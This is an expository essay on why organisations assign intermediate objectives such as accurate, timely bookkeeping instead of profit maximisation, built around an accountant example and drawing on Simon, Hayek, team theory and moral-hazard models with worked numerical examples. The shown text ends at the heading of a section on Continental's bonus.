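# Why organisations give people intermediate objectives instead of the overall goal: the accountant and profit maximisation

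## The accountant, the company's profit and the chain from ends to means

Organisations rarely ask each member to pursue the organisation's whole purpose. A hospital exists to treat patients, but its pharmacist has to dispense the right drug in the right dose, and its porter has to get a bed to the third floor. Narrower aims like these are *intermediate objectives*. Managers assign them to roles because they expect them to serve the *top-level objective*, which is whatever the organisation exists to achieve. For a company, economists usually take that to be long-run profit. Organisation theorists have long studied why organisations work this way and how the narrower aims go wrong. Economists have studied these questions too since the 1950s, in team theory (the study of groups whose members want the same outcome but know different things) and later in the theory of contracts between people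 whose interests differ.

### What the accountant sees and may decide

The company accountant is a stock example of someone given an intermediate objective. The company exists to make a profit, but her manager asks her to keep accurate books and close them on time, not to "maximise profit".

The accountant receives suppliers' invoices, bank statements, payroll files, expense claims and a list of customers who have not paid. She keeps the ledger, the running record of the company's transactions sorted into accounts. She may have to close each month's books by the fifth working day of the next, and the law sets a deadline for the tax return. She decides which account an invoice belongs to, which month to record the cost in, whether to query a bill that matches no order, and how much of an overdue debt to write off. She does not set prices, choose products or close factories, and she sees little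 of customers and nothing of competitors.

Suppose that on 2 July a bill arrives for £4,000 of work on a machine. If the accountant's objective is accuracy, she has to find out when the contractor did the work, and whether it repaired the machine (a cost of that month) or improved it (an asset whose cost the company spreads over several years). A phone call to the factory will probably settle both. If her objective is the company's profit, she would also have to estimate how each way of booking the bill changes the tax due, what the factory manager will conclude about the machine from the June figures, whether the bank will look at those figures before renewing a loan, and what it would cost if an auditor later found the entry wrong. She would have to consider whether to spend the afternoon chasing late payers or looking for a cheaper contractor instead of booking invoices. And she would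 have to decide whether "profit" means this year's or that of the next twenty years, and whether it means what the company really earns or the reported figure, which she helps to produce.

The instruction "maximise profit" works well in one setting, the elementary economics example that Herbert Simon (1996) starts from in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. An entrepreneur knows what it costs to make any quantity *q* and what that quantity will sell for. Profit is revenue minus cost, π(*q*) = *R*(*q*) − *C*(*q*), and it peaks where the derivative is zero, so that *R*′(*q*) = *C*′(*q*). The entrepreneur therefore expands output until the last unit brings in just what it costs. The instruction determines how much to produce because one person is choosing one number and knows both curves.

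Simon then adds back what the textbook leaves out. A real firm can only guess how sales respond to price. Because the future is uncertain, it has to weigh profit against risk. It must also decide which products to make and how good they should be, invent some of them, schedule the factory and find ways to sell the output. In Simon's account, each addition shifts the task from choosing the right action to finding some way of calculating, very roughly, what a good action would be. The textbook also leaves out the accountant, although the cost curve has to be worked out from accounting records.

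### The hierarchy of ends and means

Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1997, first published in 1947) describes what real organisations do instead. Simon begins with a walker who tenses a muscle to take a step, takes the step to get to a mailbox, goes to the mailbox to post a letter, and posts the letter to tell somebody something. Decisions in an organisation are linked in the same way, each one carrying out a goal from the level above. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994), a lecture note on the book, quotes the general rule that each level counts as an end for the levels below it and as a means for the levels above.

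The accountant might check the date on the contractor's bill so that the June ledger is right. The ledger has to be right so that the monthly accounts are reliable. Managers need reliable accounts to set prices and control costs, and lenders need them to judge the company's credit. Prices, costs and credit affect long-run profit.

Profit is a means too: Simon points out that most people seek economic gain for the sake of security, comfort and prestige. So even if accuracy matters only for the sake of profit, it does not follow that the accountant should aim at profit directly. By the same reasoning, she should skip profit as well and aim at the shareholders' comfort when she books invoices.

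Simon's business example is a shoe factory. The entrepreneur wants profit, the employees want wages and the customers want shoes. Nobody in the factory has to care about shoemaking for its own sake, but the entrepreneur has good reason to guide the employees by the criterion of "making shoes as efficiently as possible", because the profit comes from selling the shoes. In a passage that Simonsen quotes, Simon calls such substitute goals "intermediate objectives that stimulate action" and says that organisations supply them to their members.

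The chain is a simplification, and Simon listed its faults. It hides the comparison between alternatives that any choice involves. The accountant's chain connects accuracy to profit, but it does not show whether two more days of checking are worth closing the books two days late. It also mixes judgements of fact, such as whether lenders read the monthly accounts, with judgements of value, and takes too little account of time. Real organisations do not have a single, neat hierarchy of goals. A recreation department may want healthier children, less delinquency and something for adults to do, and never explicitly rank the three. It still gives them weights in practice through how it divides its budget, for example by spending most of the money on athletics for teenage boys.

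### Bounded rationality and operational goals

According to Simon, organisations divide the chain among different people because of *bounded rationality*, the limits on what a person can know, compute and attend to when choosing. He wrote that without such limits, the theory of administration would shrink to the single precept that people should always choose the available alternative that achieves their goals most completely. The instruction "maximise profit" would then be enough for everyone, including the accountant, provided she was willing to follow it.

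Simon (1978) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that following that precept requires knowing every alternative and all its consequences, and having a consistent scale for comparing consequences that have nothing in common. People use less demanding procedures instead. They settle for an alternative that is good enough, which Simon called *satisficing*. They replace an abstract goal with tangible subgoals whose achievement can be observed. They also divide a decision among specialists and coordinate the work through lines of communication and authority. The accountant's job is what one would expect from people who use the last two procedures.

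Narrow aims also let organisations hold people to account. Simon imagines a fire chief who is free to consult the whole range of human values, decides that parks matter more than fire engines, and turns the fire department into a recreation department. Nobody could then say whether the chief had done the job well. A finance director can check an accountant's ledger against the bank statement, but would find it much harder to check whether an odd entry reflected a sincere and sensible theory of long-run profit.

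*Organizations* (1958), by James March and Simon, calls a goal *operational* if people can tell, before acting or soon afterwards, whether an action serves it. A government's aim of promoting the general welfare is not operational, in their example, because it connects with particular actions only through subgoals. "Close the June books by the fifth working day, with every balance matching the bank's" is clearly operational. Whether profit is operational depends on the role. It is for a trader who sees a gain or loss by evening, and for a sales manager considering a one-off order with known costs. It is not for an accountant, because nobody can trace how dating one invoice correctly affected the company's earnings.

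Simon came upon the problem in Milwaukee in 1934–35, while studying playgrounds run jointly by the school board and the city's public works department. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the recreation programme was for, and neither seemed to be trying to expand their own agency, but they quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children's play. Simon's economics books implied that they should shift funds until the last dollar did equal good in either use. They could not do this because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did. The public works head thought of a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the recreation head thought of it as a place where children played together under adult guidance. Sharing the top-level objective did not help them divide the budget. March and Simon later generalised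 that people who share an operational goal can settle their differences by analysis, but they bargain when the goal is not shared or not operational.

Milwaukee is only one case, reported by the theory's own author, and public playgrounds have no profit figure. Some evidence from business comes from DeWitt Dearborn and Simon (1958), who studied what executives saw as the main problems of a company in a business-school case. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. This supports the claim that people judge a company through the subgoals they are used to. It does not show that those subgoals are good ones, and Simon did not think anything guaranteed that they would be. Several subgoals could stand in for the same abstract goal, and which one people adopt depends on their experience and position, and partly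 on self-interest and appetite for power. Someone therefore has to propose "accurate books, closed on time" as a subgoal, and may be wrong, because it cannot be deduced from "long-run profit".

### Profit as a constraint

In his 1964 article *On the Concept of Organizational Goal*, Simon considered how profit affects the decisions of employees who do not aim at it, such as the accountant. He argued that a decision normally has to meet several requirements, and that convention partly determines which of them people call the goal. Someone planning a diet can look for the cheapest one that meets certain nutritional standards, or for the most nutritious one within a certain budget. Cost is the goal in the first case and a constraint in the second, though both may lead to the same shopping list.

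This fits with how *Administrative Behavior* defines a *role*, as a specification of some, but not all, of the premises from which a person decides. Simonsen quotes the example of a park foreman, who chooses among mowing, planting, road repairs and clearing up. Others set the budget and the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreational use, and the foreman works out the rest. Here, a role consists of the decisions its holder may take, the information the holder receives and the objective that goes with the job. The accountant's premises include accounting standards, rules on who may approve a payment, a closing date and a budget for two assistants. Profit is not among them, but somebody above her chose the closing date and the size of the budget with profit in mind, so profit limits what she can do even though it isn't her objective. Simon concluded in 1964 that profit affects most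 decisions in a business in this indirect way.

Profit may be a constraint even at the top. In the Nobel lecture, Simon observes that an organisation survives as long as it can keep its employees, investors, customers and suppliers willing to take part. That requires a positive profit, but not the largest possible one. Many economists disagree with the emphasis. Milton Friedman held that the gap between satisfactory and best is too small to matter, so a theory may as well assume that firms maximise; Simon thought the gap mattered a great deal. The accountant's case does not depend on who was right, because Friedman's claim is about predicting what firms do and could hold even if only a firm's owner ever thinks about profit. *Organizations and Markets* (Simon, 1991) notes that large organisations are often highly effective although the profit motive can enter them "only by indirect means".

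The essay *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* criticises Simon more damagingly, for assuming that intermediate goals will cohere with higher ones. Mixed motives and conflicts of interest hardly figure in his model, and the essay cites Boeing and Purdue Pharma as examples of how badly organisations can decide. The criticism is a little hard on Simon, who did describe how people grow loyal to their own unit, and how support offices in particular forget that they exist to support others and force everyone to follow their standard procedures. An accounting office might, for example, return an expense claim over a missing receipt. Still, the essay is right that the theory is incomplete. Bounded rationality explains why organisations need narrower objectives, but it doesn't ensure that a particular objective serves the whole organisation or that its holder will pursue it honestly. If a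 measure is used in place of the real goal, it can also divert work from that goal.

### Instruction, pay and standard of design

A company can use its profit objective in three ways, and people often confuse them when arguing about the accountant. It can instruct her to do whatever she judges will raise profit most. It can pay her a share of the year's profit, whatever her instructions are. Or whoever designs the jobs can judge them by profit, asking which way of setting up the accounts office would give the company as a whole the higher long-run profit.

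The goal an accountant is given need not determine how the accountant is paid. An accountant can have strict orders to keep accurate books and also receive a profit-sharing bonus, or can earn a flat salary under orders to think only of profit. Simon, whom Simonsen quotes, describes employees as accepting direction in return for rewards that are generally not tied directly to the organisation's objective.

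The case for intermediate objectives is that profit is a bad instruction and a weak basis for pay in most roles, though it remains the right standard for whoever designs those roles. The owner of the shoe factory tells people to make shoes efficiently because the owner wants profit, and should change the instruction if another would earn more. The accountant can have a narrower objective and still know the company's purpose. Chester Barnard, the telephone executive whose 1938 book shaped Simon's thinking, held that executives must get people to believe in a common purpose, which is compatible with giving each of them a narrower job.

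Three reasons support the position, and one could be wrong without the others being wrong. The objection to telling the accountant to maximise profit is that this doesn't specify what she should do. She has *local information*, knowledge that comes with doing the work and is difficult or impossible to pass on to managers, such as which supplier often bills twice. But she lacks most of what she would need to work out how an entry affects the company's earnings, including what her colleagues are about to do.

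The objection to paying employees a share of profit is that it motivates them only weakly. Economists call the party who delegates a task the *principal* and the party who carries it out the *agent*. When the agent is one of several hundred employees, her extra effort barely changes the company's profit, and she receives only a fraction of what it adds.

The remaining reason is trust. Lenders, tax officials and the company's own managers rely on the books because they expect the accountant to enter the same figure whether or not it suits the company. If they learned that she chose entries for their effect on profit, they would discount everything she produced, and the company would lose much of what it employs her for. Better information or stronger motivation would not solve this problem, because they would have most reason to doubt an accountant who knew exactly which entries would raise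 profit and cared about nothing else.

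## Why "maximise profit" does not tell the accountant what to do

Suppose the accountant and everyone she works with want only the company's long-run profit. If her manager told her to maximise profit, instead of asking her to keep accurate books and meet closing dates, she would still lack much of the knowledge she needs to do it.

### Tracing an action to the company's cash flow

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, imagine a firm in which everybody shares the goal of maximising discounted cash flow (all the cash the firm will ever bring in, with later money counting for less). A salesperson deciding whether to cold-call a potential customer, or a drug-development scientist deciding whether to synthesise another variant of a molecule, cannot easily work out how the choice would affect the firm's cash flow. Firms therefore set targets for cold calls,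 molecules synthesised or patents filed, expecting these to increase cash flow, though Ethiraj and Levinthal note that they do not always do so.

Most cold calls lead to nothing, but one might bring in a customer who stays for ten years. To estimate the value of the next call, the salesperson would need to know the chance of each outcome, what the customer would buy and what the goods would cost to make at the time. She would also need to know the value of whatever else she could do with the half hour. Ethiraj and Levinthal point out that time spent on new leads is time taken from existing customers, and that the two may contribute differently to cash flow.

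This argument rests on examples and does not cover every action. An accountant who notices that a supplier has billed twice for the same £900 knows quite well what she has saved the company. Most of her work is more like the £4,000 bill for the machine. Its effect on profit depends on how the factory manager and the bank interpret the June figures, and she does not see them decide what to do.

She would also have to convert all these consequences into pounds and add them up, which people do badly. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite research in which people kept separate mental budgets for clothing and entertainment, although money is worth the same in either, and other research in which simple formulas beat expert judgement.

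### Learning from the profit figure

The accountant might try to learn from results instead. Suppose she introduces a new routine for checking invoices that adds £1,000 a year to profit. Profit also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to her work, such as changes in orders, wages and exchange rates. Say these swings have a standard deviation, or typical size, of £1,000,000. To make her task easier, suppose she knows the exact average profit under the old routine, and the swings are independent from one year to the next.

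If she averages profit over *n* years, chance will typically throw her average off by £1,000,000/√*n*, which statisticians call the standard error. A common rule of thumb is to take an effect seriously once it is twice the standard error. She therefore needs

1,000 = 2 × 1,000,000 / √*n*, or *n* = (2 × 1,000,000 / 1,000)² = 4,000,000 years.

Even after four million years she would have only an even chance of passing the test, because her estimate is as likely to fall below the true £1,000 as above it. In a company with much steadier profits, with a standard deviation of £100,000, she would still need 40,000 years. By the same formula, a chief executive whose decision adds £2,000,000 a year needs only one year. The profit figure can therefore help to judge a few very large decisions, but not hers.

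Now suppose she counts errors. The old routine left mistakes in 5% of invoices and the new one leaves them in 4%. If she processes *n* invoices under each routine, the standard error of the difference is √((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96)/*n*), or √(0.0859/*n*). The one-percentage-point difference is twice the standard error when *n* = 4 × 0.0859 / 0.01², which is about 3,400. At 1,000 invoices a month, she would need about seven months to process that many under each routine, and she would not need to know the old error rate beforehand.

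Counting errors is quick because she is only finding out whether the routine reduces them, not whether the reduction is worth the trouble. Somebody has to judge that from other knowledge. A finance director might estimate that an error costs about £8 to put right, so 120 fewer errors a year would save roughly £1,000. If the estimate is wrong and the routine costs more in staff time than it saves, the error rate will still look better every month, and nobody will discover the mistake by watching annual profit.

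### Two loyal colleagues

The accountant's best choice may also depend on what somebody else chooses, which is called *interdependence*. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory to deal with this. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group whose members share interests and beliefs but control different decisions. Arrow (1982) writes in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* that Marschak introduced the theory to bring the cost of information explicitly into the study of how organisations allocate resources. The *team problem* is to choose in advance a rule for how each member should act on what they observe, so that the rules together produce the best result on average.

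A small example has only two members, the accountant and the warehouse manager. Both look for suppliers' mistakes. She compares invoices with orders, and he counts deliveries at the gate. Each week, each of them decides how many hours to spend on this beyond a basic routine. Call her extra hours *a*₁ and his *a*₂ (a negative number means cutting the routine short). How much there is to find varies from week to week. Call it *t*₁ for her invoices and *t*₂ for his deliveries. She sees only *t*₁ and he sees only *t*₂. The company's profit from their checking is

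profit = 2(*t*₁*a*₁ + *t*₂*a*₂) − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − 2*q* *a*₁*a*₂.

The first term is what the checking brings in. The squared terms are the cost of their time, which rises faster the longer they check. The last term is the waste from overlap, since a short delivery that he has caught at the gate does not need catching again on the invoice. The number *q*, here 0.5, measures how much their work overlaps. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) uses a formula of the same shape for factories that draw on one scarce raw material.

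Suppose *t*₁ and *t*₂ are independent, each with a mean of 10 and a variance of 25. For instance, each might be 5 in a quiet week and 15 in a bad one, with equal probability. The average of *t*² is the variance plus the square of the mean, 25 + 100 = 125, and the average of *t*₁*t*₂ is 10 × 10 = 100.

In the first case, both are loyal but ignore each other. The accountant considers only 2*t*₁*a*₁ − *a*₁², the part of profit that involves her alone. This is highest at *a*₁ = *t*₁, so she chooses that, and by the same reasoning he chooses *a*₂ = *t*₂. Profit is then *t*₁² + *t*₂² − *t*₁*t*₂, which averages 125 + 125 − 100 = 150.

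They can do better without talking during the week. The accountant does not know how much he will check, but she may know the average amount he checks, *m*. Her expected profit peaks where 2*t*₁ − 2*a*₁ − 2*qm* = 0, so she should choose *a*₁ = *t*₁ − 0.5*m*. He faces the same problem, so both check the same amount on average, and *m* = 10 − 0.5*m*. This gives *m* = 6.67, so each should choose *a* = *t* − 3.33.

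To find what that rule earns, let both subtract the same number *c* from *t*. The average of *ta* is 125 − 10*c*, the average of *a*² is 25 + (10 − *c*)², and the average of *a*₁*a*₂ is (10 − *c*)². Average profit is therefore

4(125 − 10*c*) − 2[25 + (10 − *c*)²] − (10 − *c*)² = 150 + 20*c* − 3*c*².

When *c* = 0, profit is 150, the same as they earned by ignoring each other. Profit peaks at 183.3, when *c* = 3.33. The profit formula has only one peak, so no other pair of separate rules does better.

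Finally, suppose they tell each other everything at the start of the week. Profit is highest where *a*₁ + 0.5*a*₂ = *t*₁ and *a*₂ + 0.5*a*₁ = *t*₂, which gives *a*₁ = (*t*₁ − 0.5*t*₂)/0.75 and the same formula for *a*₂ with *t*₁ and *t*₂ swapped. Profit is then *t*₁*a*₁ + *t*₂*a*₂, or (*t*₁² + *t*₂² − *t*₁*t*₂)/0.75, which averages 150/0.75 = 200. They gain because each can now respond to the other's week. If both have bad weeks, each puts in 10 extra hours. If only hers is bad, she puts in 16.7 extra hours and he cuts his routine by 3.3.

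For comparison, a head office that knew only the averages could order both of them to work 6.67 extra hours every week, which would earn 133.3.

| How the two decide | What each knows about the week | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Head office fixes the hours from averages | Nothing | 133.3 |
| Each ignores the other (*a* = *t*) | Own *t* | 150 |
| Each follows the best separate rule (*a* = *t* − 3.33) | Own *t* | 183.3 |
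| They share all their information | Both *t*s | 200 |

The accountant wants the same thing and sees the same invoices in the second and third rows. The company gains 33.3 because in the third row she checks rather less than her own invoices seem to require. She could not work out how much less to check from her loyalty and the invoices alone. She would also have to know how far the two jobs overlap and how much the warehouse manager usually checks.

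The amounts are invented and depend on *q*. If the two jobs did not overlap, *q* would be zero, ignoring the colleague would cost nothing, and the last three rows would all show 250. An accountant whose work did not affect anyone else's would have less need for a rule from her superiors, though she would still have trouble tracing the effect of her actions on profit.

### Knowledge that is costly to move

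Sharing everything earns 16.7 more than the best separate rules, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. In practice it often costs more. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the classic account of why. He was arguing against central planning of whole economies. He thought its supporters paid too much attention to scientific knowledge and too little to "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle, a surplus stock that would help during an interruption of supplies, or a tramp steamer about to sail half empty. People who know of such things can use them at once. A central office would receive them as statistics, which lump together items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision.

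Hayek concluded that the decision should go to the "man on the spot", but wrote that this person also needs enough information beyond the local facts to fit the decision into the wider pattern. Market prices give a trader most of that information. When the price of tin rises, a buyer uses less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or a new use for the metal has appeared.

Hayek's trader can therefore follow "maximise profit" reasonably well, because everything the trader buys or sells has a price. The accountant cannot look up the price of a correctly dated invoice, or of an hour spent checking a delivery that the warehouse has already counted, unless the company sets internal prices. She has the local knowledge that Hayek valued, but not the prices she would need to combine it with everyone else's.

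In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) applied Hayek's idea inside the firm, focusing on how hard knowledge is to transfer. They call knowledge *specific* if it is hard to pass from one person to another and *general* if it is easy. Quantities and prices are general. Knowledge of how a particular machine behaves or what a particular person can do is specific, as is most scientific knowledge. Knowledge counts as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so handing someone a physics textbook is not enough.

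Jensen and Meckling also explain why a fact that would take ten seconds to mention can be hard to transfer. They argue that the relevant cost is that of passing on the whole body of knowledge to which the fact belongs. Suppose the accountant pays a false invoice because she did not know that the night foreman signs for deliveries without opening them. To be sure of telling her in time, the warehouse manager would have had to know in advance that this fact would matter, or else tell her everything of that sort he knew, most of which she would never use.

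A company can either pass knowledge to the person making a decision or give the decision to someone who already has the knowledge. A chief executive who tries to settle every detail of a large company is likely to make serious mistakes, because nobody can take in that much. Some decisions still belong at the top. A machine operator knows the machine, but the chief financial officer probably knows best how much the company should borrow.

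Technology can also shift the balance either way. Mrs. Fields' Cookies, an American chain, used computers to collect detailed and timely figures from its shops, so headquarters could direct them day to day and even hour to hour. The department store chain J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its local managers, who could then choose stock to suit local tastes instead of leaving the choice to buyers in New York.

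People can sometimes get most of the benefit of sharing information without sharing all of it. Groves and Radner compared several ways for a manager who allocates a scarce resource to communicate with the managers of the factories that need it. One brief exchange, in which the resource manager sent a price and the factories replied with their demands, did as well as having every factory send the resource manager a full report. As the number of factories grew, the result came close to what they would achieve if everybody had complete information. This finding depends on the quadratic formula and on the assumption that managers report honestly. Still, it suggests that a well-chosen weekly number from the warehouse might recover much of the missing 16.7. Somebody would have to work out which number to send and what the accountant should do with it.

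### Could the accountant work out her own role?

The rule *a* = *t* − 3.33 came from the profit formula alone, with no added preference for accuracy or for avoiding duplicated work. If the accountant and the warehouse manager both know the formula and the averages, and each knows that the other knows them, each can do the algebra alone and they will arrive at matching rules. For them, "maximise profit" is a complete instruction, and a narrower objective would add nothing. This is a serious objection, and team theory supports it, because it defines the members' best rules as those that best serve the common goal.

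A shared goal such as maximising profit is enough to guide people who can reason without limit and share the same beliefs. For others, deriving rules from that goal takes work, which team theorists themselves usually assign to someone other than the team's members. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, describe a team in which a central authority works out what information each member is likely to observe and specifies which messages each should send and which actions each should take. Groves and Radner suggest imagining a systems engineer who programs a set of computers, one for each manager.

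It makes sense for one person to design everyone's rules, because a single designer has to collect the necessary facts only once. To derive her own rule, the accountant would need to know how far her work overlaps with the warehouse manager's and how much he checks on average. In a company of 300 people whose jobs affect one another, she would need similar facts about the other 299, and each of them would need the same about everybody else. These facts are mostly averages and quantities, which are easy to send to head office and so count as general knowledge in Jensen and Meckling's sense. The knowledge that is hard to send, such as what is odd about this week's invoices, is needed only when somebody applies the rule, and the accountant already has it.

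A rule can be hard to derive even when it is simple. Arrow remarks that team problems are difficult to solve in general, but he worked through a manageable one. Several managers each hold a different resource and know only how much of their own they have. A joint product needs equal amounts of every resource, so anything one manager puts in beyond what the others do is wasted. Each resource also has another, less valuable use. Arrow proved that all the managers should follow the same rule of putting in everything they have up to a fixed ceiling and sending the rest to the other use.

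Suppose two managers each independently have between 0 and 100 tonnes of their resource, with every amount equally likely. A tonne of each resource together makes a product worth 1, and a tonne of either is worth 0.3 elsewhere. Let *y* be the ceiling as a fraction of 100 tonnes. Raising both ceilings by a tonne yields another unit of product only if both managers have that much, which has probability (1 − *y*)². It costs 0.3 for each manager who has it, or 0.6(1 − *y*) on average. The expected gain equals the expected cost at *y* = 0.4, so the best ceiling is 40 tonnes. The company then earns 36.9 on average. It would earn 30 if both managers kept everything for the other use, 33.3 if they put everything into the joint product, and 43.3 if each knew what the other had.

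Loyal managers who only adjusted to each other might never find that ceiling. If one of them puts in up to 60 tonnes, the other can do no better than to do the same, and this holds for any shared ceiling from 0 to 70. At 70 they would earn 35.1, and neither could raise that by changing their own rule alone. They reach 40 only if someone considers both rules together.

Larger problems can be much harder to solve. In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied two distant agents who have to make compatible decisions without communicating. If each has only two options, a computer can quickly determine whether this is possible. If at least one has three or more, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This result concerns the worst cases, and plenty of office problems are as easy as the one about checking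 invoices. But an accountant has more than one colleague and chooses among far more than three options.

Sometimes even perfect reasoners could not work out what to do from the goal alone. Suppose that the overlap between the accountant and the warehouse manager is much greater, with *q* = 1.5, that *t* is always 10 for both, and that neither may now cut the basic routine short, so extra hours cannot be negative. The company does best, earning 100, if one of them puts in 10 extra hours and the other none. If both put in 10, it loses 100, and if neither puts in any, it gains nothing. Profit is the same whichever of them does the checking, so neither can tell from the goal who should do it. Unless they already share a convention for breaking such ties, they need to talk to each other or to a manager.

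Even if the accountant had the skill and time to derive a rule from the profit formula, she would then do her daily work from the rule without going back to the formula. The rule would tell her how much to check, given the state of the week's invoices, so she would have set herself an intermediate objective. It would stay right only as long as the facts behind it did. If the warehouse installed scanners that caught most short deliveries, the overlap would change, and someone would have to derive a new rule from the profit formula.

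## What happens when everyone is paid on the company's profit

So far the accountant has wanted what the company wants. Now suppose that she wants money and finds effort tiring, and that her manager cannot see how hard she works. The company could try to align her interests with its own by paying her and everyone else a share of the profit.

### One hundredth of the proceeds

In a simple model, a company has *N* people and its output is the sum of their efforts. Each person chooses an effort *e*, on top of whatever they would do anyway for their salary. The resulting tiredness and lost free time are equivalent to a loss of *e*²/2 units of output. At the margin, a unit of effort adds 1 to output and *e* to this loss, so the best effort for the group is *e* = 1. Each person then produces 1 and loses 1/2, so the total surplus (output minus these losses) is *N*/2.

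If the company divides output equally, the accountant receives only 1/*N* of what she adds. She chooses *e* to maximise *e*/*N* − *e*²/2, which gives *e* = 1/*N*. When everybody does this, total output is 1, the total cost of effort is 1/(2*N*), and the surplus is 1 − 1/(2*N*). As a fraction of the possible *N*/2, that is

(2*N* − 1)/*N*².

Two people achieve 75% of the possible surplus, ten achieve 19%, and a hundred achieve about 2%.

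In the company of a hundred, each person ends up with about 0.01, although each would have 0.5 if they all chose *e* = 1. But if the other 99 did choose 1, the accountant would still gain by dropping from 1 to 0.01, because her share would fall by 0.0099 and she would save 0.49995 in effort. Economists call this *free-riding*, and it doesn't require her to be unusually selfish or to misunderstand the scheme. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds more generally that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal sees only the team's joint output, and suggests that this helps explain why large organisations lose efficiency as they grow.

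### Dividing the output differently

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that efficient effort is not an equilibrium under any rule that shares out exactly the whole output. If everyone were making the efficient effort, at least one person would gain by changing theirs while the others kept to it. This is true even of a rule that gives the accountant more when output is high and less when it is low.

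Border sets out the proof in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*. It adds up the pay that everyone would have to lose. Suppose that all hundred people are working at 1, and one of them cuts back to 0.9. She saves 0.5 − 0.9²/2 = 0.095, so to deter her, the rule must lower her pay by at least 0.095 when output falls from 100 to 99.9. But the company sees only total output and can't tell which of the hundred cut back. To deter them all, the rule must take at least 0.095 from each, or 9.5 altogether. Output has fallen by only 0.1, though, and a rule that shares out everything can lower total pay by only that much. Even with just two people, the rule would have to take at least 0.19, which is still more than 0.1.

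The solution is to let someone outside the group keep what its members forfeit. An owner could promise each employee 1 if output reaches 100, and nothing if it falls short. If the other 99 are working at 1, the accountant ends up 0.5 better off by doing the same and receives nothing if she slacks, so she works. Holmstrom concluded that firms that partly separate owners from workers have an advantage over partnerships, where the workers divide everything among themselves.

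This scheme has three weaknesses. If everyone else is idle, the accountant cannot get output to 100 alone, so everyone being idle is also an equilibrium. The owner collects 99.9 if output just misses the target, so he or she would profit from bribing one employee to slow down. Bad luck, such as a flood at the warehouse, would also cost a hundred hard-working people their pay.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that an outside claimant does not generally restore efficient effort when team members are risk-averse. But risk aversion can also make efficient effort possible where Holmstrom's theorem would rule it out. Under what Rasmusen called a "massacre" contract, the team still divides everything it produces, but all members except one are punished if the result is poor. In some cases this threat is enough to make everyone exert efficient effort, though an accounts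 office seems unlikely to agree to such a contract.

### The owner as monitor

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had given the owner a more active part in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They imagined two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded cargo how much each man lifted, but an observer can see who is straining and who is resting. The team therefore benefits from having a specialist who watches, adjusts individual pay and replaces people who slack.

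The monitor may slack too. Alchian and Demsetz's solution was to let the monitor keep whatever remains after the others have received their agreed wages. In the formula above, the monitor then has a share of 1 instead of 1/*N*, and so has every reason to watch carefully. Holmstrom's owner doesn't need to watch anyone, but must be able to keep the money. Under either theory, it makes sense to pay the accountant a wage and let somebody else keep the profit.

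Managers can judge lifting by watching it more easily than they can judge bookkeeping. A manager who sees an accountant at her screen cannot easily tell whether she is thinking about the £4,000 bill for the machine or about something else. So the company will probably have to pay her on some measured result, or pay her a flat salary and rely on the threat of dismissal and her professional pride.

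### Risk and the choice of measure

An outside owner can offer the accountant any share of any measure, so Holmstrom's adding-up problem no longer limits her pay. The owner still has to decide which measure to use. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes the classic model of this choice as a trade-off between incentives and insurance. If more of the accountant's pay depends on results, she tries harder, but her pay also varies more with luck. Most people dislike that risk, so the company has to pay them more on average to accept it.

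In a simple version of the model, the company pays her a salary plus *b* for each unit of a measure, which equals her effort plus random noise with variance *v*. She gains *b* from another unit of effort, so she chooses *e* = *b*. The noise gives her pay a variance of *b*²*v*. If *r* stands for how strongly she dislikes risk, bearing it is as bad for her as losing *rb*²*v*/2 for certain. The surplus is therefore

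*b* − *b*²/2 − *rb*²*v*/2,

and it peaks where 1 − *b* − *rvb* = 0. The best slope of pay is

*b* = 1/(1 + *rv*).

With no noise, the company should pay her the full value of what she adds. If *r* = 1, the best slope is 0.5 for a personal measure with variance *v* = 1, perhaps a count of errors found in a sample of her invoices. For company profit with *v* = 400, the best slope is 1/401, or about 0.0025. Profit would have that variance if it were the sum of 400 people's results, each with independent luck of variance 1.

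The surplus at the best slope is *b*/2. That is 0.25 with the personal measure and about 0.00125 with profit, compared with 0.5 if the company could see her effort directly. So even an owner free to offer her any share of profit would choose about 1/400, almost exactly her share if profit were divided equally among 400 people.

The company might pay her on both measures. Bengt Holmstrom's earlier paper, *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), gives a test for whether it should, which economists now call the *informativeness principle*. An additional measure is worth using in someone's pay if and only if it provides information about their effort that the existing measures do not.

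Suppose profit is the accountant's measured result plus the results of 399 colleagues with independent luck. If the company already knows her result, it learns nothing more about her effort from profit, and paying her on profit would only expose her to other people's luck. If instead the noise in profit is independent of the noise in her error count, profit does add a little information, and under the principle the company should use it. But the best combination of the two measures only reduces the variance from 1, for the error count alone, to 0.9975. The best slope rises from 0.5 to 0.5006 and the surplus from 0.25 to 0.2503.

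By the same test, the accountant's pay can reasonably depend on a measure she has no influence over. If suppliers sent twice as many handwritten invoices this month, knowing that helps the company judge whether a rise in errors was her fault.

The formula assumes that the personal measure rewards the right work, but a precise measure can still reward the wrong work. Gibbons gave most attention to newer models that leave out risk, including some in which an employer gets what it pays for and not what it wanted. The model also leaves out a drawback of paying the accountant on profit, which is that she helps to produce the profit figure.

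### Continental's bonus

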